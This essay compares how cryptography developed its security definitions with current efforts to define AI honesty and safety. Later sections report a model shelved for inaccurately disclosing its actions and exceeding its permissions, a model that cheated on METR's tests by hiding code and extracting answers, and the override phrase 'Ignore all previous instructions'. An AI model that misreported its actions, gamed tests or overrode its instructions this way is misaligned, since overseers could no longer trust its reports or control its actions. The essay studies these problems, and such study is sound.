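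Mark Xu of ARC replied that most people working on the problem hope to train systems to report their own reasoning faithfully, which is different from penalising deceptive thoughts. He also asked why the system would find such an elaborate way around its training before a more ordinary one. Soares answered that training a system to report its reasoning faces a similar difficulty, because the system may understand its reasoning but have no motive to report it. He conceded that his story was fanciful. The story gives little evidence of how often real systems would behave this way, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a system is safe if each of its thoughts passes a deception test.

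Cryptographers met the same kind of failure when Goldreich and Krawczyk showed that two zero-knowledge protocols can leak a secret when combined. Canetti responded with a definition that guarantees a protocol stays secure whatever else runs alongside it. A comparable definition of honesty would have to guarantee that a way of thinking stays harmless whatever the system combines it with. That requirement seems far too strong for something as general as looking at a problem differently.

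The system in the story may not deceive anyone in the philosophers' sense. It makes no false statement, and it is trying to avoid a delay, not to give anyone a false belief. A definition that requires an intention to deceive could therefore exclude the case that worries Soares. A definition based on effects could include it, but would have to cover the timing and size of requests as well as what the system says.

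### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Measurements of deception already affect which models companies release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original report didn't identify. Outsiders therefore can't tell what definition of deception OpenAI used, or how much its decision depended on deception rather than on the model exceeding its permissions.

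Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*: the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early, but it is hard to encourage that persistence while keeping a model within its permissions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model, look for the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour.

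False reports about actions are easier to define than lies about beliefs, because testers can compare a report with a log. In a security game based on this comparison, the adversary would choose the task and win if the model's report contradicted the log. But a contradiction might only mean that the model lacked correct information about what it had done, in which case the report would be inaccurate but not dishonest. To check, testers could use MASK's method and ask again in a setting that gives the model no incentive to claim success. If the model then gives the correct account, it probably had the information when it made the first report.

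Omissions are harder to handle. If a model lists ten permitted actions but leaves out an eleventh, the unauthorized use of an outside service, its report contradicts nothing in the log. A reward for avoiding contradictions would teach the model to mislead with true statements. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to specify what a report must include, and a complete list of an agent's actions during a long task could be too long for anyone to read.

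## What cryptographers needed in order to improve their definitions

Cryptographers had places to publish attacks, and the field rewarded people for finding them. When someone claims to have broken an encryption scheme, other cryptographers can usually repeat the attack themselves, which has helped them agree on when a scheme or a definition had to change. By contrast, outsiders can't check OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra.

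### Breaks that anyone can check

OCB2 is an authenticated encryption scheme that Rogaway published in 2004 and that later became part of an ISO standard. It had a security proof, and most cryptographers believed it was secure. In 2018, Inoue and Minematsu's *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* showed how to forge a ciphertext after seeing a single encrypted message.

Suppose the message has two 128-bit blocks, M₁ and M₂, and M₁ is the number 128. The ciphertext blocks are C₁ and C₂. The attacker sends the receiver a new one-block ciphertext, C₁ ⊕ 128, with the same nonce and the tag M₂ ⊕ C₂. The receiver accepts it, although the sender never produced it.

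Anyone with a copy of OCB2 can test Inoue and Minematsu's attacks, which the two confirmed on the reference code. The security definition requires the receiver to reject every ciphertext that the sender didn't produce, so nobody could reasonably argue that OCB2 still met it. Within weeks, other cryptographers extended the attack to read messages. The weakness had gone unnoticed for about 15 years, according to the slides *Attacks Only Get Better: The Case of OCB2*.

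### Publishing and rewarding attacks

Cryptographers founded the International Association for Cryptologic Research in 1982, the same year Goldwasser and Micali gave their first definition. It runs three general conferences a year (Crypto, Eurocrypt and Asiacrypt) and publishes the *Journal of Cryptology*. Since 2000 it has also run the ePrint archive, which posts papers without peer review.

*Another Look at "Provable Security"* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2004) criticized the field's own methods. It appeared in the archive as paper 152 of 2004, and the association's journal published it three years later. Inoue and Minematsu's attack appeared in the archive as paper 1,040 of 2018. The final version, written with two of the people who had extended the attack, won a best-paper award at Crypto 2019.

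Open competitions gave designers a reason to attack one another's work. In 1997 NIST announced a search for a new standard blockcipher. Cryptographers studied and attacked 15 candidates, and in 2000 NIST chose the one now called AES. *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2016) reports that CAESAR, the competition for authenticated encryption, drew 57 submissions. CAESAR tested definitions as well as schemes, because the definition OAE1 was popular enough among the entrants to make its faults worth exposing.

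Standards bodies can make a definition matter to people who have never read it. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, allows only authenticated encryption with associated data, so any browser that uses TLS 1.3 relies on a notion that theorists first defined around 2000. People who wrote definitions have also won prizes. Goldwasser and Micali shared the 2012 Turing Award, and the inventors of differential privacy won the 2017 Gödel Prize in theoretical computer science.

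More recently, cryptographers have begun to check their proofs by computer. They write the definition, the scheme and every step of the argument in a language such as EasyCrypt, and a program confirms that each step follows. In 2020 three researchers found a flaw in the proof for XMSS, a signature scheme also used as a building block of SPHINCS+, which NIST later standardised. The repair that worked for SPHINCS+ would have proved XMSS secure only in a sense too weak for its users. In 2023 another team published a new proof for XMSS and checked it in EasyCrypt. A program can confirm a proof that a scheme meets a given definition, but people still have to notice when the definition is too weak.

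### Rogaway's account of definitions

Rogaway thinks people construct definitions to meet the needs of a particular community, and that a definition is good only to the extent that it serves that community. Many cryptographers talk instead as if the right definitions were waiting to be discovered. Rogaway says definitions often need many revisions and much backtracking, and he doesn't think the process ever ends.

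Rogaway would therefore judge a definition by the work that follows from it. His model is NP-completeness, which dates from 1971 and identifies the hardest problems in a large class. By 1995, about 6,000 papers a year were using the term. But the number of papers can't be the whole test. OAE1 also attracted a great deal of work within two years, yet Rogaway called it wrong because it failed to describe what its users needed. He adds that such criticism is hard to make once many people have built on a definition, since it casts doubt on their work too.

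He also argues that a community's habits can keep its members from noticing other ways to write a definition. For example, a hash function such as SHA-1 turns a string of any length into a 160-bit string. A collision is a pair of different strings with the same output. Collisions must exist, because there are more 161-bit strings than outputs, but they should be hard to find.

No hash function can meet the obvious definition of collision resistance, that no efficient algorithm outputs a collision, because some very short program has a collision written into it and prints it, even if nobody knows which program that is. In 1987 Ivan Damgård concluded that one must define security for a family of functions, from which the user picks one at random. SHA-1 is a single function, but as a student Rogaway thought Damgård's conclusion was beyond dispute.

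In 2006 Phillip Rogaway pointed out that theorists could keep using a single hash function if their theorems gave an explicit method for turning any attack on a protocol into a collision. Anyone who knew an attack could then use it to find a collision.

A definition for a trained AI model would face the same difficulty. If some prompt makes the model misbehave, a short program can print it. A useful definition would have to account for how hard the prompt is to find.

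### Garbled circuits

Researchers can also use an idea for decades without noticing that it needs a definition. In talks in the 1980s, Andrew Yao described garbled circuits, which let two people compute something from their private data, such as which of them is richer, without showing each other the data.

An ordinary circuit has wires that carry 0 or 1. In a garbled circuit, each wire has two random-looking strings, called tokens, one for 0 and one for 1. Someone who holds one token for each input of a gate can compute the correct token for its output but can't tell what the tokens mean. For example, a gate that outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1 might have tokens A and B for 0 and 1 on its left wire, C and D on its right wire, and E and F on its output wire. Someone holding A and D can compute E without learning that the inputs were 0 and 1. They can learn what a token means only at the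 end of the circuit.

More than a thousand papers used garbled circuits, but for about 25 years nobody defined what garbling on its own should achieve. Rogaway thinks this happened because researchers saw it as a technique for solving other problems. In 2012 he, Bellare and Hoang published a definition. Its syntax splits a function into three parts:

- An encoding turns the input into tokens.
- The garbled function turns those tokens into output tokens.
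- A decoding turns the output tokens into the answer.

In the privacy game, the adversary chooses two functions and an input for each. It receives all the garbled material for one pair, including the decoding information, and must say which pair it got. Both pairs must give the same answer, or the adversary could tell them apart just by decoding the answer. They must also agree on anything the scheme openly leaks, such as the size of the circuit. For the gate above, the inputs 0 and 1 give the same answer as two zeros, so a secure scheme must hide which of these inputs were used.

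The definition had practical results. Bellare, Hoang, Rogaway and another colleague used a cleaner description of circuits to reduce the work per gate to about one AES computation, or 7.5 nanoseconds. They also found that ordinary garbling can fail against an adversary that adapts its choices as the protocol runs. Some earlier papers had assumed it was safe, so their claims were wrong.

Rogaway and Yusi Zhang found a similar gap in the layered encryption used by Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. People had described the technique in detail but had not precisely defined its goal.

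### Theorists and practitioners

The early choice of asymptotic definitions divided cryptographers who might otherwise have noticed such gaps sooner. The founders of the field came from complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A blockcipher has a fixed size, so theorists tended to think they could say nothing rigorous about it. Goldwasser and Micali's definition was for public-key encryption, and nobody adapted it to shared-key encryption until 1997. Rogaway attributes the 15-year delay more to lack of interest than to technical difficulty.

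When Rogaway and Bellare moved from MIT to IBM, they found colleagues taking what they called the two-hat approach, in which the same person wrote papers for theory conferences but designed or attacked real systems by intuition. Rogaway also found what he calls a "shadow" community, whose members studied protocols such as Kerberos but rarely appeared at the main cryptography conferences, and few of whom called themselves cryptographers.

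One introduction to Kerberos was a play in which Athena, a system developer, keeps proposing designs and Euripides keeps breaking them. When he runs out of objections, the design of Kerberos is complete. Rogaway was dismayed, because cryptographers had learned to avoid this method of repairing a design until no one can find another flaw. ARC's game between a builder and a breaker is much like this, although ARC uses it to look for a method that works in the worst case.

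Concrete security let theorists give practitioners numbers they could use. In 1994 Bellare, Joe Kilian and Rogaway proved that CBC-MAC is secure for messages of equal length if its blockcipher is secure. If the blockcipher is AES and an attacker sees tags for a billion one-kilobyte messages, the attacker's chance of forging a tag for another exceeds the insecurity of AES by at most 2⁻⁵⁵. An engineer can use that bound to decide how often to change keys.

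Their approach spread slowly, and other divisions remained. In 2016 Rogaway noted that researchers who work on privacy tools such as Tor still had their own conferences, and he saw no good reason for the separation.

### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, who helped invent elliptic-curve cryptography, wrote his critiques with Menezes, who also disputed the proof for HMQV. In the journal version of their critique, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) argued that the theorem-and-proof approach is "often of limited relevance" to cryptography and leads to confusing papers. They said there are sometimes good intuitive reasons to reject what a proof seems to show.

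In *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011), Koblitz and Menezes found "a surprising amount of uncertainty" about which definitions were right, and added that even elegant ones ignore many kinds of attack. Their review of 15 years of critiques, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, includes a table of major results whose proofs contained mistakes, beginning with OAEP.

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) replied harshly to Koblitz and Menezes's original critique, calling it "reactionary". He mainly argued that a designer's intuition is an especially poor guide to security because attackers do what the designer didn't expect. He also objected that Koblitz and Menezes sometimes treated a small change to a proven scheme, such as dropping one bit, as harmless. He argued that they couldn't know this if the proof used that bit.

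Goldreich blamed many failures on definitions. For example, if a definition requires only that an attacker can't recover the whole message, a scheme that encrypts just the second half can be proven secure. He also defended artificial counterexamples, which Koblitz and Menezes took as a sign that no realistic ones existed. Unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks had also once seemed artificial, but they turned out to harm real systems.

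The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Goldreich disliked the term "provable security" and wanted to abolish the random-oracle model. He also warned against treating polynomial time as essential to the theory, since it is only a convenient simplification.

The later record supports parts of both positions. OAEP and OCB2 don't fit Goldreich's explanation, because their goals were sound but their proofs were wrong. He allowed for mistakes but claimed, without giving figures, that schemes based on intuition fail far more often. Koblitz and Menezes were right that a proof can create too much confidence. However, the break of OCB2 was so clear because the scheme had a precise goal, which is a good reason to keep writing definitions even when one doubts the proofs.

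### Alignment research in 2025 and 2026

People who attack AI models find plenty of weaknesses. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes training models to refuse harmful requests as a cat-and-mouse game. It reports that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. It also cites a comparison of nine attacks and four defences in which the defences were generally ineffective. Attacks are easy enough that bloggers maintain lists of working ones, while each defence takes substantial effort and often fails against the next attack.

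Some funders now ask for the kind of work cryptographers did. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of its research agenda, AISI asks for limits on how much information a model can hide in ordinary-looking text. Known methods of doing this with cryptographic guarantees seem to need longer chains of computation than a language model performs internally, so AISI also asks whether a model could learn them.

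AISI wants better definitions of when a model is defendable against backdoors. In ARC's game, the defender's winning strategy is to learn an imitation of the model from examples. AISI asks for a natural class of functions that nobody can learn efficiently, but for which a defender can still detect the backdoor efficiently. Finding one would show that defence doesn't always depend on learning. This part of the agenda concerns hiding and detection, and doesn't include defining honesty or corrigibility.

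Several cryptographers have turned to the subject. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan teach it at MIT, and Boaz Barak, who helped prove black-box obfuscation impossible, joined OpenAI in 2024. Vaikuntanathan told fellow cryptographers that they might have to think differently. He described cryptography as "theory first, adversarial, maximalistic" and machine learning as "empirical, optimistic, pragmatic".

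Rogaway says cryptographers rarely use experiments or observations when they write definitions. They choose the scheme's algorithms, so they know what the definition refers to. But nobody designed the beliefs or goals of a language model, so researchers need experiments to find out whether it has anything that a definition of honesty could refer to. Alignment also has something like the two-hat problem, since the people who define corrigibility and the people who test models for it mostly work separately.

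### How to count cheating

Agreeing on the winning condition can be hard even for a test of ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a model software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. It uses the results to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The evaluation's estimate depends heavily on how one treats these attempts.

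| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several long tasks, and the highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

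METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. But a tester has to detect the cheating and decide what each task disallows. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The CCA2 game has a simpler rule, because anyone can check whether a submitted ciphertext matches the target.

The misbehaviour is also ambiguous evidence about safety. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such obvious cheating and concealment. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. An encryption scheme can't change its behaviour when it is being tested, so years of failed attacks are better evidence that the scheme is secure than a clean record would be that such a model is safe.

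METR's access also came with conditions that cryptographers attacking a published scheme don't face. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions and had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check only for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.
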